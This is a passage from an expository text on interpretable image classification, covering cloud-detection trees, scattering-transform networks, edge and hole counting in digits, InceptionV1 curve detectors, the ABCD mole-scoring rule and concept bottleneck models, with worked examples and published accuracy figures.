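The 2007 paper notes that all these figures are too high for the Arctic as a whole, because the expert left the edges of clear and cloudy regions unlabelled. In the partly cloudy scenes, the tree and the MODIS mask agreed on 88% of the labelled squares but on only 71% of the unlabelled ones.

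The group also tried a more flexible classifier, quadratic discriminant analysis. It fits a bell-shaped distribution f(x) over the three features to each class and calculates

P(clear) = π₁f₁(x) ÷ (π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x)),

where class 1 is clear, class 2 is cloudy, and π₁ and π₂ are their shares of the training data. This gives a probability instead of a bare yes or no. With the tree's own answers as training labels, its average accuracy was also about 92%, according to slides from a talk by one of the group, Yu (2007), in *Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle and Hyperspectral Satellite Images*. So the readable tree lost no accuracy on average compared with a curved boundary in the same three features.

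On the partly cloudy scenes, discriminant analysis trained on half of the expert's labels was 88.45% accurate with the three features, 87.51% with the raw brightness from five MISR cameras, and 96.43% with six raw measurements from MODIS, most of them infrared. Switching to the MODIS measurements therefore improved accuracy far more than computing the features did. But the training and test squares came from the same scenes, so this comparison could not show the main advantage Yu claims for the features, which is that they stay stable from one pass to the next. In her plots they did, while the raw brightness of clear and cloudy squares shifted between passes, so a classifier trained on the raw brightness from one pass did poorly on the next.

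*Interpretable machine learning* (2019) cites the study as a model example of feature design, in which talking with climate scientists and exploring the data led to features that needed no expert labels. This is nearly correct, but according to the slides, expert labels were used once, to set the starting values for the two bell curves.

The task suited a decision tree unusually well. One calibrated instrument took all the images, on a path that it repeats every 16 days, and NASA aligned them on a fixed grid. Researchers could predict from physics how clouds and ice would differ, and the tree had to separate only two classes. The program also classified each small square separately, so it never had to find an object or distinguish it from a background.

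Even so, the tree failed in predictable ways. Where the views were poorly aligned, the correlation fell and the tree classified clear ground as cloudy. At question 1, it classified very smooth clouds as clear. Its accuracy was only about 70% on a few blocks of images. Over Antarctica, the angular index would need the backward-looking cameras, because the satellite crosses the sunlit side of the Earth from north to south. Anne Nolin, who introduced the index with colleagues in 2002, has since helped to build a neural network for the same instrument. *Cloud Detection over Sea Ice Using a Neural Network*, by Mosadegh and Nolin, presents it as a new approach to detecting clouds over sea ice.

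### A network that starts as a known algorithm

Most texture tasks have more than two classes and no physical theory to suggest the features. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) start with general texture statistics and adjust them through training. Before training, their network exactly implements a known algorithm, the scattering transform. Training then changes the network's weights, with a penalty for moving them far from their starting values.

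The scattering transform uses wavelets, which are small filters whose weights form a few fading stripes and add up to zero. Each wavelet has a fixed orientation and stripe width. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Slide a wavelet over the image, as a convolutional network does with its filters.
2. Keep the size of each result and drop its sign. Real wavelets come in pairs with shifted stripes, and their outputs *a* and *b* combine into √(a² + b²), which hardly changes if the stripes in the image move a little.
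3. Average the sizes over a large area. The result measures how much striping of that width and direction the area contains.
4. Before averaging, also apply a coarser wavelet to the map of sizes, then take sizes and average again. This measures whether the fine striping is evenly spread or comes in clumps.

The statistics from steps 3 and 4 are the averages of |x ∗ ψ₁| and ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂|, where ∗ means sliding a filter over an image.

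Two single rows of pixels show why step 4 is necessary. In this simplified version, the first filter subtracts each pixel's value from the next one's, and the second subtracts the mean size of two neighbouring differences from the mean size of the two before them.

```
Row A    pixels         40 80 80 40 40 80 80 40 40
         first sizes    40  0 40  0 40  0 40  0      average 20
         second sizes    0  0  0  0  0               average  0

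Row B    pixels         40 80 40 80 40 40 40 40 40
         first sizes    40 40 40 40  0  0  0  0      average 20
         second sizes    0 20 40 20  0               average 16
```

Row A has even stripes throughout, and row B has fine stripes on the left and none on the right. The first average is the same for both rows, and only the second average differs.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the statistics capture what people recognise as texture by adjusting random noise until its statistics matched those of a photograph. They report that the results look like the same texture in a new arrangement. For colour images, they also had to match the correlations between the red, green and blue values.

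A person can say what each statistic measures when it combines only one or two wavelets. But the network sends every map through up to six blocks, and each block turns one map into five: a blurred copy and one map for each of four orientations. Six blocks produce 5⁶ = 15,625 statistics for each colour channel. The final classifier adds them all up with learned weights, so in Lipton's terms the model is far from simulatable even before its filters change.

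Training has two stages. At first only the final classifier learns. Then the filters may change too, and the program minimises

error + λ × distance between the current and the original filter weights.

A large λ keeps the filters close to the original wavelets. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gap between training and test error, assuming that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the output. This limit grows with R ÷ √M, where R is the distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. Staying close to the known algorithm should therefore help most when images are scarce.

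They tested the method on photographs of textures (DTD, with 47 classes of 120 images each), satellite images of land use (EuroSAT), photographs of materials (MINC-2500) and a large set of surface textures (SuroTex). The table gives test accuracy after training on all the training data, averaged over repeated runs.

| Network | DTD | EuroSAT | MINC-2500 | SuroTex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering transform | 35.42% | 87.10% | 40.57% | 94.60% |
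| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 40.80% | 91.98% | 50.03% | 97.63% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 43.25% | 94.45% | 57.19% | 98.87% |
| Same design, random start | 34.10% | 91.98% | 55.36% | 98.77% |
| Fixed wavelets, learned mixing | 21.93% | 91.95% | 69.61% | 99.47% |

The known starting point helped most with little data. With one training image per class, the fine-tuned network (λ = 0) reached 60% accuracy on SuroTex, compared with 49% from a random start and 35% for the fixed transform. With all the data, a penalty of λ = 1 lowered accuracy by 1 to 7 percentage points relative to λ = 0. With less data, a penalty sometimes raised accuracy slightly, but always by less than the variation between runs.

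The last row of the table is an earlier design by John Zarka and colleagues, in which every filter is an exact, unchanging wavelet and training only decides how to combine the outputs. On MINC-2500, which Zhang and colleagues consider the least texture-like of the four sets, it beat the fixed transform by 29 points. That gain came entirely from the learned combinations, which nobody has put into words. None of the networks was first trained on a large collection of photographs, as is usual, so the table doesn't show how much less accurate the approach is than common practice.

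Zhang and colleagues checked in three ways how much of the original algorithm remained after training. First, they tested whether each filter's weights added up to zero, as a wavelet's must. The typical fine-tuned filter nearly met this condition, while filters trained from a random start clearly failed it. The worst fine-tuned filters drifted further as the training set grew, though the penalty limited this. Second, they compared each filter with the closest true wavelet and found that fine-tuned filters matched theirs better than randomly started ones that had moved equally far. Third, they compared the orientation, stripe frequency and width of these closest wavelets with the original values. With λ = 1 the values hardly changed, but with λ = 0 they changed considerably on every dataset except EuroSAT. On three of the four datasets, the most accurate version had therefore also drifted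 noticeably from the algorithm that was supposed to explain it.

These checks concern the shape of the filters. The scattering transform never mixes information between channels, but the trainable network has extra weights that do. These weights start at zero, and the original algorithm does not explain what they do after training.

### Where conditions on pixels break

A condition on pixel values may give a different result when the light changes, even if the object is the same. The table shows the features of the striped patch recalculated under three changes. In the last change, each new pixel is the average of a two-by-two block of pixels from a larger area with the same stripes.

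| Feature | Original | Half the light | 50 added to every pixel | Twice as far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness | 60 | 30 | 110 | 60 |
| Contrast | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Neighbour contrast | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Local binary pattern | 34 | 34 | 34 | 255 |

Neither change of light affects the local binary pattern, because it depends only on which pixel is brighter. Dimmer light does not change the angular index for clouds either, since halving F and N leaves their ratio the same. However, the local binary pattern ignores the size of a difference, so stripes of 59 and 61, which are almost invisible, get the same code as stripes of 40 and 80. On a plain wall, where neighbouring pixels differ only by camera noise, the codes are close to random.

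Only the mean brightness stays the same when the distance changes, because the stripes have merged into an even grey. A lower-resolution camera has the same effect. The cloud classifier avoided this problem because its satellite always photographs the ground from about the same height, but a person with a phone may take a picture from any distance.

Colour conditions are just as fragile. A leaf pixel with red 100, green 120 and blue 70 counts as green at noon. If evening light raises its red value by 30%, red becomes 130 and the pixel no longer counts. Most cameras correct for the colour of the light automatically, but the correction varies by model, so two phones can give different green shares for the same lawn. A person would call the lawn green in both photographs, and is therefore more consistent than the pixel rule in this case.

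Backgrounds cause a different kind of error, in which the value is correct but describes the background rather than the object. Suppose that most training photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show sand. The rule "if the green share is above 0.5, the label is cow" will then do well on similar photographs but fail for a cow on a beach. A classifier for Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, made a similar error because it relied on the colour of the vegetation. Anyone who reads the cow rule can at least suspect a problem, because cows aren't green. Counting colours only inside the animal's outline would solve the problem, but the program would first have to find that outline.

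## Edges, curves, line ends and holes

An object's outline is made of edges, places where brightness changes sharply between neighboring pixels. Short formulas can find these edges. In clean drawings, short procedures can also count holes and line ends, but finding curves in photographs is much harder.

### Edges as differences

The simplest edge filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. On the row 40, 40, 80, 80, it gives 0, 40, 0, so the edge lies between the second and third pixels.

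Single differences also pick up camera noise, so most programs combine several rows or columns. Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman proposed a well-known pair of filters in 1968, one measuring change from left to right and the other from top to bottom.

```
Image             Across            Down
40 40 80          -1  0  1          -1 -2 -1
40 80 80          -2  0  2           0  0  0
80 80 80          -1  0  1           1  2  1
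```

Multiplying and adding as before gives 120 for the first filter and 120 for the second. The strength of the edge is

√(across² + down²) = √(120² + 120²) ≈ 170,

and because the two sums are equal, the picture gets brighter at 45 degrees, towards the lower right.

"Edge strength above 100" is a checkable condition, and a reader can picture what it means. Like contrast, though, edge strength depends on the lighting. In half the light, the strength of this edge falls to 85 and it fails the condition. The filters also miss thin lines. On the patch of one-pixel stripes from the previous section, both give 0 everywhere, because the columns on either side of any pixel are equally bright. A filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 would detect those stripes.

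Edges also differ from outlines. A shadow on a wall has a strong edge, and a white cat on a white sofa may have almost none. A program that has found all the edges in a photograph must still determine which ones belong to the object and how they join up.

### Counting line ends and holes

Drawings in black ink on blank paper avoid most of these problems. Here are three digits with strokes one pixel wide.

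```
Zero         Five         Eight
. X X X .    X X X X X    . X X X .
X . . . X    X . . . .    X . . . X
X . . . X    X X X X .    . X X X .
X . . . X    . . . . X    X . . . X
. X X X .    X X X X .    . X X X .
```

A line end is an ink pixel with exactly one ink pixel among its eight neighbours. The five has two line ends, at the upper right and the lower left. Every ink pixel in the zero and the eight has at least two ink neighbours, so these digits have none.

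A program can count holes by starting from the blank pixels around the drawing and marking every blank pixel it can reach by moving up, down, left or right. Each separate blank area left unmarked is a hole. In the zero, the program marks the four corner pixels and leaves one unmarked area of nine pixels. If it could also move diagonally, it would pass between the ink pixels at each corner and find no hole. The procedure must therefore treat diagonal neighbours as connected when they are ink but not when they are blank.

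A computer can get almost the same information without following the paint. The Euler number of a drawing is

E = connected pieces − holes,

and S. B. Gray showed in 1971 how to calculate it from blocks of two by two pixels. After adding a blank border, the program looks at every such block and counts those with one ink pixel (n₁), those with three (n₃), and those with two ink pixels diagonally opposite each other (n_d). Then

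E = (n₁ − n₃ − 2n_d) ÷ 4.

| Drawing | Line ends | Holes | n₁ | n₃ | n_d | Euler number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Five | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Eight | 0 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 8 | −1 |

The formula works because it counts corners. A block with one ink pixel is a corner that points outwards, a block with three is a corner that points inwards, and a diagonal pair contains two inward corners. The outer boundary of a piece always has four more outward corners than inward ones, and the boundary of a hole has four fewer. Subtracting the inward corners from the outward ones and dividing by four therefore gives the number of pieces minus the number of holes.

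The Euler number does not give the number of pieces and the number of holes separately. An eight with a stray dot beside it has two pieces and two holes, so its Euler number is 0, the same as for a clean zero. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a related limit for classifiers that add up weighted tests, each on a limited number of pixels, and compare the total with a threshold. If such a classifier has to work for images of every size, the only properties it can decide, among those that stretching and bending leave unchanged, are the ones that depend on the Euler number alone. It therefore cannot decide whether a drawing is in one piece. The theorem also covers the BagNets of Brendel and Bethge, which add up scores for small squares. A person checks whether a drawing is in one piece by tracing the line with a finger, and each step depends on the one before.

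With these counts, a decision tree for the three digits needs only two questions:

1. Does the drawing have any line ends? If yes, the label is 5. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does it have more than one hole? If yes, the label is 8. If no, it is 0.

A person can compute both features, and moving, enlarging or tilting the drawing doesn't change the labels as long as the strokes stay clean. The tree also works when the top bar of a 5 is drawn separately with a gap, as many people do. The gap adds line ends and changes the Euler number to 2, but the answer to question 1 is still yes.

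### Gaps and thick strokes

The same tree fails on small defects that a human reader would hardly notice.

| Drawing | Line ends | Holes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero without its top middle pixel | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Eight without its top middle pixel | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Five with every pixel enlarged to a two-by-two block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two drawings, a single missing pixel creates two line ends and lets the paint into a hole. A program could repair this by joining a line end to any ink that lies straight across one blank pixel. That would restore the zero and the eight, but it would also close the lower loop of the intact five and turn it into a six, because only one blank pixel separates the five's lower left end from its middle bar. In drawings this small, no rule based on width can distinguish accidental gaps from those that belong to the digit's shape. People can, because they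 recognise the digit as a whole, but then they are doing more than following the written steps.

The enlarged five fails for a different reason. In a stroke two pixels thick, even a pixel at the tip has three ink neighbours, so the drawing has no line ends by the definition above. Handwritten digits in standard datasets usually have strokes several pixels thick with grey borders, so a program needs a threshold for how dark an ink pixel must be, and must then reduce each stroke to its middle line.

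This reduction is called thinning. A widely used method, which T. Y. Zhang and C. Y. Suen published in 1984, peels pixels off the strokes in alternating passes. It removes an ink pixel if all of the following hold:

1. It has between two and six ink neighbours. This protects line ends, which have one, and the inside of a thick stroke.
2. On one trip around its eight neighbours, blank changes to ink exactly once. If that happened twice, the pixel could be a bridge between two parts of the stroke, and removing it could cut the stroke.
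3. In the first pass, the pixel to its right or the one below is blank, or both the one above and the one to its left are. In the second pass, these directions are reversed.

The program removes all the pixels found in a pass at the same time and repeats the two passes until nothing changes. Here is what happens to a solid bar.

```
Start            After pass 1     After pass 2
X X X X X X X    . X X X X X .    . . . . . . .
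X X X X X X X    X X X X X X .    . X X X X . .
X X X X X X X    . . . . . . .    . . . . . . .
```

The four remaining pixels form a line with two proper ends, and further passes don't change it. A person could follow these steps on squared paper, though a full-sized digit would take a long time. In practice, they would draw a line along the middle of each stroke and count its ends, which nearly always gives the same result.

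Thinning doesn't close gaps, and it can't restore a hole that a thick pen filled in, such as the upper loop of an 8. It also creates errors. A bump on the side of a thick stroke can leave a short spur, which adds a false line end. Programs usually remove spurs below some length, which is another number the programmer has to choose. A dot of two by two pixels disappears because all its pixels meet all three conditions in the first pass.

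After thinning, even a curve has a simple definition. A program follows the line pixel by pixel, records the direction of each step, and adds up the turns. Around the top of the zero, starting two pixels below the upper left corner, the steps go up, up, up-right, right, right, down-right, down, down. The line turns right four times, by 45 degrees each time, for a total of 180 degrees. At the upper left corner of the five, the direction changes by 90 degrees in a single step. A condition such as "turns at least 90 degrees the same way, never more than 45 at once" separates the curve from the corner.

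Photographs have no such lines to follow. The rim of a cup may be bright against a dark table on one side and nearly invisible on the other, and the cup's pattern may contain stronger edges than the rim. Thinning and tracing would need many extra rules to handle this. Networks trained on photographs learn to detect curves without anyone writing a definition of a curve.

### Ten curve detectors in InceptionV1

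Layer 3b of InceptionV1 contains ten neurons that respond to curves. Olah and colleagues report that each neuron fires for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at its own preferred angle. The network was trained only to label photographs, and the curve detectors developed because later layers could use them, for example to detect circles and spirals.

Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI spent months studying these ten neurons, much of it on one called 3b:379, which fires in about 11% of cases. To find out what makes it fire, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, sorting them into curves at the right angle, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle. The strongest activations came reliably from curves.

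But strong activations are rare, and most of the time when the neuron fires, it fires weakly. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level *a* by how often it occurs:

contribution of *a* = *a* × p(*a*).

An activation of 20 that occurs in 9% of cases would contribute 1.8 to the neuron's average output, as would an activation of 600 that occurs in 0.3% of cases. Measured by this contribution, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of what 3b:379 passes on to later layers.

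The other 45% came from images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. The researchers attribute much of it to labelling mistakes. After hundreds of images, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could not tell faint curves from illusions. When the team made pictures of what had activated the neuron in these cases, many showed subtle curves that he had missed. The researchers suggest that the neuron is better at finding curves than people are.

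This may be right, but the evidence isn't independent. The method builds its pictures from the neuron's inputs, many of which are curve detectors, so it could make a weak or accidental response look like a curve. If the neuron does find curves that people cannot see, that is a problem for a rule model, because a reader looking at the image would judge the condition "there is a curve here" false when it is true.

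Artificial drawings gave a stricter test, because the researchers could choose the exact angle and radius of each curve. Simple drawn curves made the neurons fire up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The colour of the curves and whether they were filled in made little difference. The neurons responded more weakly to two straight lines meeting at an angle, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. In another test, the researchers rotated photographs that made one neuron fire. As the photographs turned, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle fired instead.

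The neurons also differ in two ways from what people mean by a curve. They seem to fire more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This is clearest in pictures that a computer has adjusted to increase a neuron's output. The researchers list several possible reasons, such as the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces, but favour none. More seriously, in tests with drawn curves, barely visible changes in angle or radius could move an activation by several standard deviations. A condition with a fixed threshold on such a neuron could therefore hold for one drawing and fail for another that looks almost identical.

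### How the network builds a curve

The network builds these neurons up over several layers. The first layer has small striped edge filters, much like the wavelets of the scattering transform. Later neurons combine these into lines and small curves, which neurons in layer 3b combine into larger curves.

Olah and colleagues examined the last step in detail. Each early curve detector connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights. If both are tuned to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid trace the curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the early detector responds to a short piece of curve at many points along the arc. If the early detector is tuned to the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative.

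Suppose, to simplify, that the arc crosses five cells of the grid, each with a weight of 2, and that the bias is −5. If the early detector outputs 1 in all five cells, the later neuron outputs 10 − 5 = 5. If a gap in the line changes one of those 1s to 0, the later neuron outputs 3 and still fires. It stops firing only if three or more cells are 0. This is an advantage over counting holes, where one missing pixel changed the label. However, the sum does not clearly define how broken a curve can be before it stops being a curve.

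Transformers can learn a similar solution, although they have no sliding filters after the first step. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a feature for the upper half of a curve back through earlier layers. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which then combines with more line detectors to form the more complex upper-curve detector.

### Writing the network by hand

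Cammarata, Goh and colleagues checked their understanding of the curve-detection mechanism by rebuilding it in a network whose weights come from their account of how it works instead of from training (*Curve Circuits*, 2021). Olah made the first version without copying the weights of InceptionV1, and Cammarata extended it. In his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes it as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program that fills in the weights.

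The roughly 50,000 weights are too many to write out separately, but most of them repeat a few patterns. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, show that the ten curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of one detector, and that the weights leading to them rotate as well. They compare this to finding the same function pasted many times into a program, which a reader has to understand only once.

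Suppose ten early curve neurons feed ten later ones, with a five-by-five grid of weights connecting each pair. That makes 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights. If, apart from rotation, each grid depends only on the angle between its two neurons, ten grids with a total of 250 weights describe them all. Line and edge detectors also come in rotated copies. Across the whole circuit, this repetition reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to roughly a thousand numbers, which follow from a few instructions such as "excite along the curve".

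The copies in the trained network are not exact. Olah and colleagues warn that some families are missing a member, and that one neuron may be connected slightly differently from the rest, so treating them all as copies could hide an exception. The ten curve detectors also leave gaps between their angles, and Gorton used sparse autoencoders to find more curve features in those gaps.

Olah and colleagues also tested whether rotation is the organising principle. They trained a new network in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It was very inaccurate because nobody had tuned it, but it learned detectors for curves, boundaries and parted fur that resembled the families in InceptionV1. They had predicted this result, which makes it better evidence than a pattern found afterwards in an existing network.

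A newer study suggests that even ten copies may be the wrong way to count. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that a network may store a visual concept as a small region with its own coordinates, whereas sparse autoencoders look for single directions. For a curve, one could use two numbers,

(s × cos θ, s × sin θ),

where *s* is how strongly a curve is present and θ is its angle. Each of the ten neurons would then read off how close θ is to its own preferred angle. Fel and colleagues report that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 do read from one continuous set of this kind, although it is more complicated than a plain circle.

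They first tested their method on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. Its three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The test favoured the method because the data followed the same assumptions. If the result for InceptionV1 holds up, a rule about curves could test whether a curve is present and which way it opens, instead of using ten conditions with ten thresholds.

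### What the hand-written network proves

According to *Curve Circuits*, the hand-written curve neurons approximate the trained ones on drawn curves over a range of radii and angles. The hand-written network is not an equal replacement on photographs, because it lacks much of the original's tolerance of colour and texture. The trained network has additional neurons and many small weights that help it detect curves in fur, in shadow or between two similar colours. The hand-written version captures the core of the algorithm but leaves out most of what makes it work on ordinary pictures.

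Writing weights by hand is still an unusually demanding test of understanding, because a wrong account of the mechanism is unlikely to produce working weights. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah calls being able to do this "a very high standard for understanding systems". In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, the philosopher Rabiza (2024) describes the work as an example of a method familiar from biology and neuroscience. Researchers using this method take a mechanism apart, assign a function to each part, and may then use what they have learned to build a working model.

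Very little of the network has passed this test. In his slides, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. This is the team's own judgement, and nobody has written replacement weights for most of these neurons. Olah also wrote that nobody completely understood any non-trivial neural network.

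The researchers can explain the curve algorithm, predict what a change to it would do and write a new version, but they can't carry it out by hand. At five seconds per weight for the multiplication and addition, using all 50,000 weights once would take about 69 hours. The full calculation would take longer, because a convolutional network uses most of its weights at many positions. In Lipton's terms, the hand-written network is close to decomposable, because its parts have intuitive explanations, but far from simulatable. The hole counter is both decomposable and simulatable, at least for a small drawing.

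A person can tell within a second whether a picture contains a curve, but they do so by eye, without following written steps, and Cammarata's labels show that their answer can differ from the neuron's. If the hand-written network checks a rule's condition "there is a curve at the upper left", the reader knows what kind of calculation decides the answer. The reader learns more from this than from a filter name such as "bathtub", but still needs a computer to do the calculation.

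## Named parts and attributes, checked by people or by networks

Many visual conditions are written in words people already use, such as "the mole ends abruptly on this side" or "the bird has black wings". Pixel arithmetic alone can't check them, so a person or a trained network has to judge them.

### Scoring a mole by eye

Dermatologists have long used conditions of this kind to decide whether a mole may be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They put oil on the skin to make its top layer more transparent, then look at the mole through a dermatoscope, a hand-held lens that magnifies about ten times. In *ABCD Rule of Dermatoscopy* (1994), Wilhelm Stolz and colleagues proposed the ABCD rule for scoring what dermatologists see. *The ABCD rule of dermatoscopy*, a follow-up by Nachbar, Stolz and colleagues (1994), reports that the rule's four features came from a statistical analysis of 31 candidates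 in 157 patients.

| Feature | What the doctor does | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Imagines two lines crossing at right angles over the mole, turned to give the lowest score, and counts the lines whose two sides differ | 0–2 | 1.3 |
| Border | Divides the mole into eight segments and counts those where the pigment pattern stops abruptly at the edge | 0–8 | 0.1 |
| Colours | Counts how many of six colours appear: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black | 1–6 | 0.5 |
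| Differential structures | Counts how many of five structures appear: a network of lines, even areas, dots, globules and streaks | 1–5 | 0.5 |

The doctor multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. A total above 5.45 means melanoma, and one between 4.75 and 5.45 is suspicious enough to justify removing the mole. One melanoma that Nachbar and colleagues illustrate was asymmetric across one line, had an abrupt edge in all eight segments, and contained three colours and four structures:

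1.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 1.3 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.0 = 5.6.

This is a weighted sum with a threshold, like a single neuron, but with only four named inputs. Anyone can do the arithmetic, but the result still depends on four judgements. If a second doctor found abrupt edges in six segments instead of eight, the total would be 5.4 and the mole would no longer count as melanoma. A doctor who saw no asymmetry would get 4.3 and might leave the mole alone.

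### Accuracy in two clinics

Nachbar and colleagues scored 69 melanomas and 103 harmless moles on patients before surgery. Two decades later, Ahnlide, Bjellerup and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of ABCD Rule of Dermoscopy in Clinical Practice*, did the same with 46 melanomas and 263 harmless moles at a Swedish hospital that had used the rule for more than ten years. Both groups also recorded the diagnoses doctors had made without relying on the score.

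| Patients and method | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1991–92, score above 5.45 | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Germany, 1991–92, doctors without the rule | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| Sweden, 2013–14, score above 4.75 | 83% | 45% |
| Sweden, 2013–14, score above 5.45 | 74% | 67% |
| Sweden, 2013–14, doctors' own diagnosis | 74% | 91% |

In Sweden, the rule with the higher cut-off and the doctors each detected 34 of the 46 melanomas, but the rule gave 86 false alarms and the doctors only 23. Ahnlide and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two studies to the choice of moles. In the German study, surgeons removed moles with low scores at patients' request, so the harmless group included many that looked harmless. Swedish surgeons removed nearly all of theirs on a doctor's advice, so even the harmless ones had looked suspicious. Half of the Swedish melanomas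 were also at the earliest stage, before the cancer grows into deeper skin, when they can look much like ordinary moles.

The Swedish figures are therefore a better guide to how the rule performs on hard cases. They don't isolate how much using a short formula reduces performance, because the doctors also knew the patient's history and had examined the rest of the skin.

Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues (2003), in *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*, asked 40 experienced dermatoscope users to judge photographs of 108 lesions over the internet. When the experts judged the whole pattern without a score, they detected 83.7% of melanomas and recognised 83.4% of harmless moles. With the ABCD rule and two other checklists, they detected a similar share of melanomas, but the share of harmless moles they recognised was 12 to 13 percentage points lower.

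Asymmetry accounts for much of the rule's ability to separate melanomas from harmless moles. *Incorporating Colour Information for Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Melanoma from Dermoscopy Images*, a survey of computer methods, reports that 96% of the melanomas and 24% of the harmless moles in the data of Stolz and colleagues got the full two points for asymmetry. In the internet study, the shares were 86% and 30%. The single condition "asymmetric across both lines" would therefore have done about as well as the checklists in that study, with a quarter of the work.

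### How far observers agree

A feature is human-computable only if different people get the same value for it. Argenziano and colleagues measured this agreement for each part of the rule using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They also asked each expert to score the pictures of 20 of the lesions a second time.

| Judgement | Agreement between experts | Agreement of an expert with their own earlier answer |
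|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Border | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Colours | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Structures | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Final answer of the ABCD rule | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Each expert was fairly consistent, so their judgments were not random guesses. But the experts used different personal standards. The written steps allow this because they don't define how quickly pigment must fade before an edge stops being "abrupt", or where light brown becomes dark brown.

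A later study, *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016), found much the same with a wider range of participants. It collected judgements on 477 lesions from 130 people, just over half of them qualified dermatologists. On a similar scale, agreement was 0.37 for the symmetry of the outline and of the pattern, 0.36 for the number of colours and 0.16 for the border. The two studies used different statistics, so small differences between them mean little, but the border had the lowest agreement of the ABCD features in both. For comparison, people in the tests by Kim and colleagues reached 0.73 when naming the shapes of everyday objects.

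The experts agreed more on the final answer than on any single feature. This is partly because the border, on which they agreed least, can add at most 0.8 points to the total, and because disagreements about features don't change the answer when the total is far from the cut-off. Ahnlide and colleagues also point out that an expert starts to recognise a mole at first glance, and that this influences how they then score its features. If so, some of the agreement comes from that first impression, which the written steps are supposed to replace.

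Voting is one remedy. When Argenziano and colleagues used the majority answer of the 40 experts, the checklists detected 96.3% of the melanomas. A majority is more reliable than one person, but few patients can be examined by 40 experts.

### Concept bottleneck models

A network can also be the checker. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first predicts named attributes, which the literature calls concepts, and the program then chooses the label from those predictions alone. Researchers built such systems for faces and animals in 2009, before deep networks that skip the attributes overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, returned to the idea with deep networks. Their method has four steps:

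1. People label each training image with its attributes as well as its class.
2. A network *g* learns to predict a score for every attribute from the image *x*.
3. A smaller model *f* learns to predict the class from the attribute scores.
4. For a new image, the answer is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

"Concept Bottleneck Models" reports results on two tasks. The first was to name the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The second was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.

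They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, *f* learns from people's attribute labels and never sees the network's scores until it has finished. In sequential training, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together and minimise

error in the label + λ × error in the attributes,

where a small λ lets the network neglect the attributes for the sake of the label. In the table, the error for knees is the root mean square error, so 0.4 means that the model was typically off by about 0.4 of a grade.

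| Training | Birds, accuracy | Birds, wrong attributes | Knees, error in grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network, no attributes | 82.5% | – | 0.441 |

For birds, requiring a network to classify through attributes lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The gap may be larger in the fairest comparison, which is with an ordinary network that learned the attributes as a side task but did not have to classify through them. That network reached 83.8%.

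Using only the ten named features did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. Radiologists use these features when they assign the grade, so the features leave out little that the grade depends on. Bird species are not defined by a fixed list of attributes, so a list of 112 can miss the difference between two similar sparrows.

The knee model also needed less data. With about a quarter of the training images, the sequential version did as well as the ordinary network with all of them. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a simple case in which every relation is linear. Let *d* be the number of inputs, *k* the number of attributes, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the amounts of random noise in the attributes and in the label. With very many training examples, the avoidable error of the independent model, divided by that of the ordinary one, is at most

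((k ÷ d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

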